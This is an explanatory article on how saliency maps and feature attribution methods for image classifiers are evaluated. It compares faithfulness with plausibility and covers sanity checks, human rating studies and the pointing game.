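# Evaluating feature attributions by visual inspection, pointing games and human-AI tasks

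## Saliency maps and the question of faithfulness

A feature attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a pixel, an image region or a word, by how much it contributed to a machine learning model's output. A saliency map shows these scores as a heatmap over the image or highlighting over the text. People who build or use a model look at these maps to find out why it gave a particular answer, because a deep neural network computes its output in millions of small arithmetic steps that nobody can read directly. A map helps them only if it matches what the model used, and researchers still disagree about how to check that.

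*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) illustrates an experiment on how people work with an image classifier using a photograph of a bee eater that the classifier labelled "lorikeet", a small, brightly coloured parrot. The classifier was ResNet-34, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The photograph is an adversarial image, which means the experimenters had altered it slightly to make the network fail. A heatmap from a method called Grad-CAM highlights the bird and leaves the rest dark, which looks sensible even though the label is wrong.

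The participants had to say whether the label was correct. It is harder to tell whether the map accurately shows what the network relied on. The network may have got "lorikeet" from the bird's plumage, in which case the map is accurate even though the label is wrong. But the alteration could shift any pixel in the image, not just those on the bird, by up to about 6% of the brightness range, so changes in the background may also have influenced the network. The highlighting on the bird provides little evidence either way, since heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong, as Nguyen and colleagues observed.

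### What an attribution method computes

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents an attribution method as a function φ that takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d numbers, φ(f, x), one for each feature. For an image classifier, f is the score of one chosen class, so the same photograph has one map for "lorikeet" and another for "bee eater". Methods differ in how they compute these numbers.

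Plain gradients are the simplest saliency method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore change the score a lot.

A gradient can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of a signal (for images, often a black picture) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline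 to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the example now gives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in F. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass that computes gradients. At each rectified unit, which passes on positive values and sets negative ones to zero, the method blocks the backward signal if either that signal or the unit's forward input is negative. The resulting saliency maps are much sharper, but they are no longer true gradients.

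Grad-CAM uses the coarse spatial maps produced by the network's last convolutional layer. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, it weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part. Because the maps are coarse, the resulting heatmaps are soft and blob-like.

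LIME and extremal perturbation both work by changing the input. LIME hides different parts of the input, records the outputs, fits a linear model to them and reports its coefficients. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, instead search for the smooth mask of a fixed area, such as 5% of the image, that keeps the class score highest when everything outside it is blurred. Repeating the search at several sizes shows how small the region can be while still keeping the score at a chosen level.

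These methods can disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a 2022 comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that papers on explanation often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the attribution is to people, or how closely it matches what they would have marked themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation is an approximation and so loses some of the computation it describes. They illustrate why the distinction matters with a judge who sees a model's prediction that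 a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no cue to distrust it.

Guided backpropagation is an example of plausibility without faithfulness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps after each step. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this check, but guided backpropagation failed it. Its map of a bird stays much the same throughout the randomization, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which calls the method close to an edge detector. Because the outline remains after everything the network learned has been erased, it cannot be evidence of what the network learned. Yet *A Theoretical Explanation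 for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) describes these maps as more interpretable to humans than plain gradients and less sensitive to the class in question.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation check depends on the data and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the task is built differently. The 2018 failure therefore counts against the method's maps for the networks and images tested, but it isn't enough reason to discard every map the method has produced. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed a great deal once the weights were random.

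A saliency map can be faithful without being plausible. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues, who devised LIME, described a classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background, an example that Wang and colleagues recount. A map that highlighted the snow and not the animal would be faithful to this model, but most people who didn't know how the classifier worked would probably conclude that the attribution method was broken.

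### Why there is usually no answer key

Someone who knows birds can check the label "lorikeet" by looking at the photograph, but there is no comparable way to check the heatmap against ResNet-34. Every weight in the network can be inspected, but the computation is not divided into contributions from each pixel, and the output alone does not determine those contributions. Wang and colleagues point out that there are d unknown scores and only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit.

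Even a model small enough to understand completely can have more than one correct attribution. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changes between the baseline and the input. Any claim about what the model relied on is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the baseline, and a heatmap seldom shows which baseline its maker chose.

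It is also hard to tell a bad map from a bad model. If the heatmap had highlighted a branch and ignored the bird, the method might have been wrong, or the network might really have used the branch. Sundararajan and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem in 2017, when their map of a cabbage butterfly also marked pixels on the leaf. Context can legitimately contribute to a prediction, so the marked leaf pixels didn't show whether the map was right or wrong. They reported that no empirical test they could think of could separate faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and side effects of altering the image, so they set out axioms that a good method should satisfy, including completeness. Axioms rule out some methods, but Wang and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy them and still give no meaningful explanation.

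Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't supply the correct explanation to check a saliency map against, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the map.

Experimenters can build a model or dataset so that they know which features the model must use, which is called controlled ground truth. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful map for the digit network has to highlight the digit. Almost no classifier that people use in practice comes with this guarantee.

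### Expert-grounded and functional-grounded evaluation

Without ground truth for attributions, evaluators need a substitute standard. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, which introduces a benchmark called Meta-Rank, divide evaluation methods into two types. Expert-grounded evaluation relies on human judgement, annotation or performance. Functional-grounded evaluation uses only computation on the model, typically comparing its output with and without certain features.

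*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) offers an older and finer division. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but it simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations or predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human experiment and uses a formal proxy for explanation quality.

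Duan's expert-grounded school mostly matches the top two tiers combined. The exception is the pointing game, which compares a map with regions that people marked beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues list it among "automatic" metrics because it needs no participants when the test is run, but Duan and colleagues call it expert-grounded because people set the standard of correctness.

| Evaluation | Duan and colleagues | Doshi-Velez and Kim |
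|---|---|---|
| Doctors diagnose patients with the model's maps in view | expert-grounded | application-grounded |
| Lay participants judge whether a label is correct | expert-grounded | human-grounded |
| A program compares maps with regions people marked earlier | expert-grounded | functionally-grounded |
| A program removes high-scoring pixels and reruns the model | functional-grounded | functionally-grounded |

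Whether an evaluation tests faithfulness depends more on where its standard comes from than on whether it includes a laboratory study with people. A bounding box around a bird marks where an annotator saw the bird, regardless of what the network did.

"Expert" is a loose label. Duan and colleagues cite the lorikeet study as expert-grounded, but 320 of its participants were lay people recruited through Prolific, with English as a first language the only demographic filter. Another 11 were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, who were experts on heatmaps but not necessarily on birds. In other evaluations, the "experts" are the annotators who drew boxes around objects, often years earlier and for a different purpose.

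The usual functionally grounded evaluation is the perturbation test. The tester ranks the pixels by their scores, overwrites the highest-ranked ones with a flat colour or values estimated from neighbouring pixels, for instance, and runs the model again. If the map is faithful, the model's performance should fall steeply. Duan and colleagues measure this as the average drop over a set of images, repeated for growing shares of removed pixels. The test can also remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should barely change performance, and other versions restore the top-ranked pixels to an image that has lost them. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a computationally intensive variant, remove and retrain, which trains a new model on the altered images so that its training data includes such alterations.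 Their own alternative fills the gaps in a way that makes the removed area hard to detect and skips the retraining, which saved up to 99% of the computation. All these tests evaluate maps against the model's behaviour rather than human opinion, but they have faults, such as the risk that performance falls because the altered image resembles nothing in the training data.

Evaluations that rely on people take three main forms. In visual inspection, people look at saliency maps and judge them, either informally or through ratings, rankings and forced choices. The pointing game counts a hit when a map's highest point falls inside the region people marked for the object, usually a rectangular bounding box. In human-AI tasks, researchers give people the map, ask them to decide something, such as whether to accept the label "lorikeet" or what the model will output next, and measure how often they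 are right.

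## Visual inspection of heatmaps

The simplest kind of visual inspection is looking at the figures in research papers. Researchers who propose an attribution method show its saliency maps for a few photographs, usually next to maps from older methods, and expect readers to see that the new maps look better. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used a photograph of a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and its map for "boxer" covers only the dog, whereas guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for both classes.

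Other studies ask participants to judge the heatmaps. In a rating study, participants score one map at a time, often from 1 to 5, on a question such as whether they would have explained the label the same way. In a ranking, they put several methods' maps of one image in order, and in a forced choice, they pick the better of two. Rankings and forced choices always produce a winner, even if every map is wrong, so they don't show whether the winning method is good or only the least bad. Ratings don't have this problem, but each participant has to decide what a score of 3 means.

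### How often papers rely on examples

Many papers in explainable AI, the wider field that includes feature attribution, support their methods only with individual examples that look convincing. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, found that 1 in 3 papers relied exclusively on such anecdotal evidence and that 1 in 5 ran a user study. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) reports that many computer vision studies still compare heatmaps with the objects in an image by eye, often alongside numerical measures.

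Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a much lower figure for studies with people. Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which 253 had a title or abstract containing a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They reviewed those 253 by hand and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested their explanations on people. The search missed papers that described their experiment only as a "user study" or mentioned it only in the main text, so the figure is better read as a lower bound. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria are hard to get right, but point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

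Some of the 128 studies were weak evidence. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them choose between the new method and a clearly worse baseline, such as one with grammatical errors.

### From a convincing map to a faithful one

A good-looking map is evidence of faithfulness only if some argument connects the two. Papers seldom spell the argument out, but it has to run roughly like this:

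1. The model relies on what a person would rely on.
2. This map highlights what a person would rely on.
3. So this map shows what the model relies on.

Classifiers often rely on features other than the intended ones. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues trained the VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%.

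This is a good case for looking at maps, but it doesn't follow the argument above. A viewer who accepted the first premise would have rejected these maps, just as they would reject a map that highlighted the snow behind the wolves. The maps were useful because they suggested a hypothesis, which the count and the retraining then supported. The premise is also circular in practice, because people want saliency maps largely to find out whether a model relies on the right things, and they can't learn that from a map if they had to assume it to approve the map.

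Whether a heatmap seems to highlight what a person would rely on depends on how the researcher draws it. Many attribution methods give positive scores to pixels that raise the class score and negative scores to pixels that lower it. If the researcher plots absolute values, two maps that differ only in sign look identical. A blurry heatmap over a bird leaves even more to the viewer's interpretation, since it covers the beak, the plumage and a bit of the branch, and any of them could be the reason for the model's prediction.

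Even if the model relies on the bird and the map highlights it, the map may be right only by luck. A program that always highlighted the largest animal would also be right about this photograph. To trust the method on the next image, we need to know that its map would have been different if the model had relied on something else, and no single map can show that. In another 2016 experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the cat and the dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. They took this as a sign that the method is robust. That reading is defensible, because a map for "boxer" shows where the evidence for a boxer is, however weak. But someone who saw only those two maps could not have known that the network now classified the photograph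 as an airliner.

### The Grad-CAM rater studies

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with paid online workers, which became a model for later work. Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap and guided backpropagation's sharp map pixel by pixel.

The 2016 study of class naming used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection, that contained exactly two labelled categories, such as a person and a horse. It mapped each category with guided backpropagation, with an older, related technique called deconvolution, and with each of these multiplied by Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM is called Guided Grad-CAM. There were 90 image-category pairs per technique, or 360 maps, and each map received nine ratings. The 43 workers looked at a map and said which of the two categories it depicted. They were right 44.44%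 of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Combining deconvolution with Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%.

Guessing between two options gives about 50%, so the workers learned nothing about the class from guided backpropagation's maps, and even with the best maps they chose wrongly almost four times in ten. The task measures whether a method's map changes with the class in a way people can recognise. This is somewhat relevant to faithfulness, because a method that produces the same map for "person" and "horse" can't explain why the network scored them differently, unless the network used the same pixels for both. A high score is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because workers could name the class nearly every time from a cut-out of the horse made without any network. A faithful map could also score badly, for instance if the network recognised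 horses by the fence behind them.

Selvaraju and colleagues also remarked that deconvolution separated the classes better than guided backpropagation, even though guided backpropagation's maps are more pleasing to look at.

Their second study, also from 2016, tested whether maps help people recognise the better of two models. VGG-16 is more accurate on PASCAL than an older network, AlexNet, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so that workers could not tell the networks apart by their predictions. They showed 54 workers one map from each network, in random order, and asked them to compare the networks on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, where +1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and +2 clearly more reliable. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

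The workers picked the better network from the maps alone, but it is less clear what in the maps they were responding to. VGG-16 and AlexNet differ in architecture as well as accuracy, and architecture affects how a map looks even before a network has learned anything. VGG-16's maps may just have been neater. Comparing a well-trained and a badly trained network with the same architecture would have separated the effect of accuracy from that of architecture. Because the study used only one pair of networks, it can't show that workers would still pick the better model if the worse one produced neater maps.

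Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately from these ratings, by covering patches of the image and recording how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between a map's scores and these changes was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The order agrees with the workers' preferences, but all three correlations are low.

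### Random weights, shuffled labels and an edge detector

Two years later, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation both failed the weight randomisation check. Workers had preferred Guided Grad-CAM in the reliability study. Erasing all the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, took 17 steps. In a second version of the check, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a single layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

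The maps from both methods barely changed, whichever layer's weights the researchers randomized. The same happened with a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation's map for the trained network was almost indistinguishable from its map for a network with entirely random weights. A radiologist would see a plausible outline of the bones in either map.

Integrated gradients and a simpler method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. A viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks had lost their weights, but the rank correlation between the original scores and the new ones dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The correlation stayed high only if one ignored the signs. Here the eye and the numbers disagreed, and Adebayo and colleagues traced the disagreement to the multiplication.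 Both methods compute something close to

Eᵢ = xᵢ × gᵢ

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and gᵢ is a gradient. In a picture of a handwritten digit the background is black, so xᵢ = 0 there and Eᵢ = 0 whatever the gradient is. Even if the gradients are pure noise, the map has the shape of the digit.

Which methods pass depends somewhat on the similarity measure. By structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the original maps as guided backpropagation's did, although the 2018 paper counts Grad-CAM among the methods that passed.

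In the other check, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the training examples right, which it could do only by memorising them. It did no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradients changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps broke up into more scattered regions. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. The digit also remained visible with integrated gradients, though many of the scores had changed sign. A map can therefore look like a sensible explanation of "zero" even when the network has learned nothing general about zeros.

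To show how little a plausible outline proves, Adebayo and colleagues put the maps next to the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no training data and no classifier, yet its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, most of all to those from guided backpropagation and its variants. They also worked out why a network might produce edges, using a tiny one with a single 3 × 3 filter w, rectified units and an output that adds everything up. The gradient at a pixel is

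∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1 and each a is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 if it is not. In an evenly coloured patch the neighbouring units are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge some are active and others aren't, so the value changes and the edge stands out. None of this requires w to have learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deep networks, but they proved it only for this small one.

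They concluded that "visual inspection is insufficient" for telling methods that depend on the model from methods that in effect only process the image, and they warned of confirmation bias in people who read highlighted edges as reasons. They tested no participants, so their suggestion that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one rests on their own reading of the figures. For the methods whose maps barely changed, though, an experiment would add little, because people can't tell a trained network's map from a random network's if the two look the same.

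### The dispute over the checks

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld objected to the inference that a method is faulty if its map stays the same when the network is randomized. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A map of the digit is therefore right for the trained network, and it may also be right for a random network that preserves the image reasonably well. The two maps would then match because of the task, even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object, may have the same problem.

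They argue, in the terms of causal inference, that the task confounds any estimate of how much the model affects the map, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher uses for the comparison. Age would confound a comparison of two drugs in the same way if doctors gave one of them mainly to older patients. The remedy is to compare across several tasks, including some where the correct map for a trained network should look different from the map for an untrained one.

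In one of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify which ones. In another, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from the espresso's group of classes. They fine-tuned a network on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and for one that hadn't been fine-tuned highlighted both halves. Plain gradients behaved the same way. On this evidence, Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. They argued that the check may be too weak to separate the methods people use, though they did not defend methods that ignore the model.

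The objection doesn't justify visual inspection of ordinary images. If a map of the digit would look right for both a trained network and a random one, its looking right is no evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld's own evidence is a set of example maps for readers to look at. These examples are more informative than usual because the tasks have a controlled ground truth. A network can do well on the pairs only by using the half that determines the label. But the espresso and baboon are only a few examples, and the network was wrong on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

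### Fixed criteria and aggregated maps

Some researchers still inspect maps by eye but have tried to make the inspection more systematic. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, wrote a scoring guide for maps of object detectors, which are networks that name the objects in an image and draw boxes around them. They randomised each detector's weights, compared the new map with the original and answered six questions: whether the map looks like the output of an edge detector, whether it highlights only the object in question (which the map of a random network should not do), whether it highlights more than one object, whether its texture has changed, whether it contains artefacts such as a checkerboard, and whether the range of its values has changed. Each answer earned +1 or −1, and a method that earned at least one +1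 got an extra point, so the maximum was 7.

Padmanabhan and colleagues scored four attribution methods on three detectors, taking the majority pattern over 15 randomly sampled detections. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on SSD, an older one. The methods differed only on Faster R-CNN, where integrated gradients and its smoothed version scored 5, and guided backpropagation and its smoothed version scored 1. They concluded that explanation quality depends more on the detector than on the attribution method.

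Guided backpropagation's perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 is effectively a score for plain gradients, because the two methods differ only at rectified linear units (ReLUs) and EfficientDet-D0 has none. The guide makes the judgement more explicit and helps show how a map changes when weights are lost, but it can't show that the trained detector's map is correct. Padmanabhan and colleagues themselves call the analysis subjective.

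Another weakness of example figures is that somebody chooses them. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, addressed this by summarising whole datasets in a figure. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, gave the grid to a network, and computed the attribution map for the class in the top left corner. They scored each map's localisation as the share of its positive attribution that fell in the correct quarter. A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. They sorted the maps by score, divided them into six groups and averaged the maps in each group. The averages are readable because the correct quarter is always in the same place.

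Rao and colleagues deliberately made the groups unequal. Most methods behaved consistently on the bulk of the images and differed at the extremes, so the best 2% and the worst 2% each got their own group. With 2,000 maps per method in each setting, the best 2% contains 40 maps, enough for an author to fill a paper's figures with examples that are unrepresentative of the method. A follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), also prints individual examples, but it picks the map at the median position of each group.

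Sorting removes the selection, but the localisation score still assumes that the network used only the correct quarter. In a grid with two breeds of dog, the network's score for one breed may well draw on the other dog, so a map that highlights both could be faithful. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version in which the network processes each photograph separately and has a separate output stage for each, so nothing outside the correct quarter can influence its class score. They put a photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, and some methods still highlighted it, which is a definite error that a viewer can see at a glance.

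They also found that comparisons between methods can mislead when the methods are applied at different layers. Grad-CAM usually works on a network's last spatial layer, while gradient methods go back to the pixels, so Grad-CAM explains a much smaller part of the network. When the researchers applied the methods at the same layer, the performance differences between some of them almost disappeared. A reader who prefers Grad-CAM's tidy blob to a speckled gradient map may therefore be responding only to the choice of layer.

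### Ratings at scale and a program that imitates them

The largest collection of human ratings comes from the PASTA project. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024, final version 2026), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues used 20 methods to explain several classifiers' predictions on 1,000 images from four datasets. Fourteen of the methods produce saliency maps, and the other six produce lists of weighted concepts, such as "wheel" or "beak". Twenty-four participants, all based in India, gave 633,000 ratings on a five-point scale. Five people rated each explanation on each of six questions.

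Participants rated whether the explanation was consistent with how they would explain the predicted class, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, whether people of different backgrounds would understand it, and (in two questions) how much it changed when the image was altered. Average scores were about 3.5 for the two questions on understanding and about 2.8 for agreement and trust. Participants generally preferred saliency maps to lists of concepts, and LIME was among the methods they favoured most often.

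Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the ratings for saliency maps with a faithfulness measure based on perturbation tests. They perturbed the pixels in four ways, including the hard-to-detect filling that Rong and colleagues devised. No correlation between the faithfulness measure and the ratings on any of the six questions was larger than about 0.11, and most were below 0.07. Kazmierczak and colleagues take this to mean that ratings and faithfulness measures capture different things, and write that agreement with a model's internal functioning is "beyond the reach of human judgment".

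The near-zero correlations are what one would expect if raters can't see faithfulness, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because the faithfulness measure hardly distinguished the methods. Grad-CAM, EigenCAM and FullGrad all averaged 0.11 or 0.12 on a ResNet-50 classifier and 0.02 on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. With scores this close, the correlations could be near zero even if raters can see faithfulness.

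The data only partly support the view that the participants were simply checking whether a map matched their own idea of the object. Fifteen participants wrote down or drew a box around what had led them to the label. They gave slightly higher ratings to lists of concepts that resembled what they had written. Their ratings of saliency maps did not correlate with the amount of highlighting inside the box, but correlated somewhat with the total amount of highlighting, the amount outside the box and how spread out it was. The overall look of a map seems to have mattered more than its overlap with the marked region.

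Because studies like this are expensive, Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a program to predict the ratings. An existing network trained on images and text converts the photograph with its heatmap into a list of numbers, and a small network computes a score from those numbers and the predicted label. The researchers tested the program on images and methods not in its training data. On the question about agreement, its best version scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the most common human answer and 0 is chance. Individual participants scored 0.85, which is slightly inflated because each participant's own answer helped determine the most common one. On ease of understanding, the program scored only 0.24, compared with 0.73 for participants.

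Even if the program imitated the participants perfectly, it would only reproduce their visual judgments. It receives the heatmap, the photograph and the label, but no information about the classifier's weights or how its output changes when pixels change. It must therefore give the same score to two networks that rely on different features if they have the same heatmap and label for an image. A high score can mean that people like these 24 participants would probably approve of the map. This is useful for choosing between displays once another method has established that they are equally faithful.

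Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE to optimise directly for predicted human ratings. RISE builds a heatmap by covering parts of an image with random masks and recording the effect on the class score. They replaced some or all of that effect with the predicted rating. For one photograph of an indoor scene, using only the predicted rating raised the heatmap's rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut its measured faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The new map highlighted regions that had no basis in the original and left out others that did. In another example, the rating rose and faithfulness hardly changed. The researchers accept that a method that optimises only for human preference neglects the model and may be useless as an explanation.

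Choosing among existing maps did not reduce faithfulness. When the program picked the best-rated of several methods for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, against 0.058 for all the methods together. The researchers concluded that one can make explanations more appealing without making them less faithful. But a selection rule almost unrelated to faithfulness would give the same result, since it would neither help nor hurt on average.

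The program also gave lower scores to maps from larger vision transformers, at least for methods that use the network's internal activations. Kazmierczak and colleagues think the most likely cause is clutter in the background of the maps, because some large transformers store information in image patches that show nothing of interest. If so, the highlighted background may accurately show where these networks store information they use, and the program scores the maps lower because a person would not have looked there.

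## The pointing game

The pointing game also relies on human judgement, but annotators supply it before anyone computes a map, by marking where the objects are in a set of images. Nobody has to look at the maps, so researchers can score tens of thousands of them and get the same result every time.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They wanted to find objects using a classifier that had learned only which objects an image contains, not where they are, and they wrote that this aim went beyond explaining the classifier's decisions. The game suits that aim well, but other researchers have since used it to compare attribution methods as explanations, which requires the further assumption that the classifier relied on the object the annotators marked.

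### Scoring a map

For one image, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a category that annotators marked in the image, such as "elephant". The choice depends on the true label, whatever the classifier would have predicted.
2. Compute the map for that category and enlarge it to the size of the image.
3. Find the map's highest point.
4. Extend the marked region of every elephant by 15 pixels.
5. Count a hit if the point lies in any of the extended regions, and a miss otherwise.

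The accuracy for a category c is

Acc(c) = hits(c) / (hits(c) + misses(c))

and the overall score is the average over all categories. Suppose that 90 of 100 maps for "person" are hits, but only 2 of 10 for "sheep". The accuracies are 0.90 and 0.20, so the overall score is 0.55, although 84% of the maps were hits. Averaging in this way keeps common categories from dominating, but it makes small samples treacherous. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, found that TorchRay, the benchmark software that Fong and colleagues used, gives 0% to any category with no images in the sample. This is the main reason why Grad-CAM scored only 48.9% on the first 100 images of one collection and 57.1% on the first 1,000.

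Zhang and colleagues added the 15-pixel margin to be fair to methods that produce coarse maps. Class activation mapping (CAM), the technique that Grad-CAM generalises, produced maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side. That side of the image was 224 pixels, so each cell covered 32 pixels, and a peak could be off by half a cell, or 16 pixels, even if the map was right. The margin helps small objects most. A box of 20 by 20 pixels grows to 50 by 50, more than six times its area, while the area of a 200 by 200 box grows by only about a third.

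The game uses only one point per map, so a method doesn't have to highlight the whole object. It also doesn't test whether the classifier is accurate. A network that gives "elephant" a very low score can still get a hit if its map for "elephant" peaks on the elephant.

### The original results and the centre of the image

Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC 2007, where annotators drew bounding boxes around objects, and 40,137 images of everyday scenes from COCO, where annotators outlined objects from 80 categories. They also reported results for a difficult subset. An image counts as difficult for a category if the marked objects of that category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

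Their own method, excitation backprop, starts with a probability of 1 at the chosen class and passes it down through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to each one's activation times its connecting weight, and gives nothing to units connected by a negative weight. A contrastive version reverses the signs of the weights into the class score to compute a second map, for "not elephant", and subtracts it from the map for "elephant". This removes regions that count equally for and against the class.

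These are the accuracies, in per cent, that they reported in 2016 for GoogLeNet, the network on which most methods did best:

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Plain gradients | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
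| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The baseline in the top row always picks the middle of the image, without using an attribution method or a network. It is right more than two times in three on VOC because many of the photographs show one large object near the centre. Plain gradients score less than 10 points higher. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back through the layers of a network. On CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet, it scored 68.1% on VOC, slightly worse than always picking the centre.

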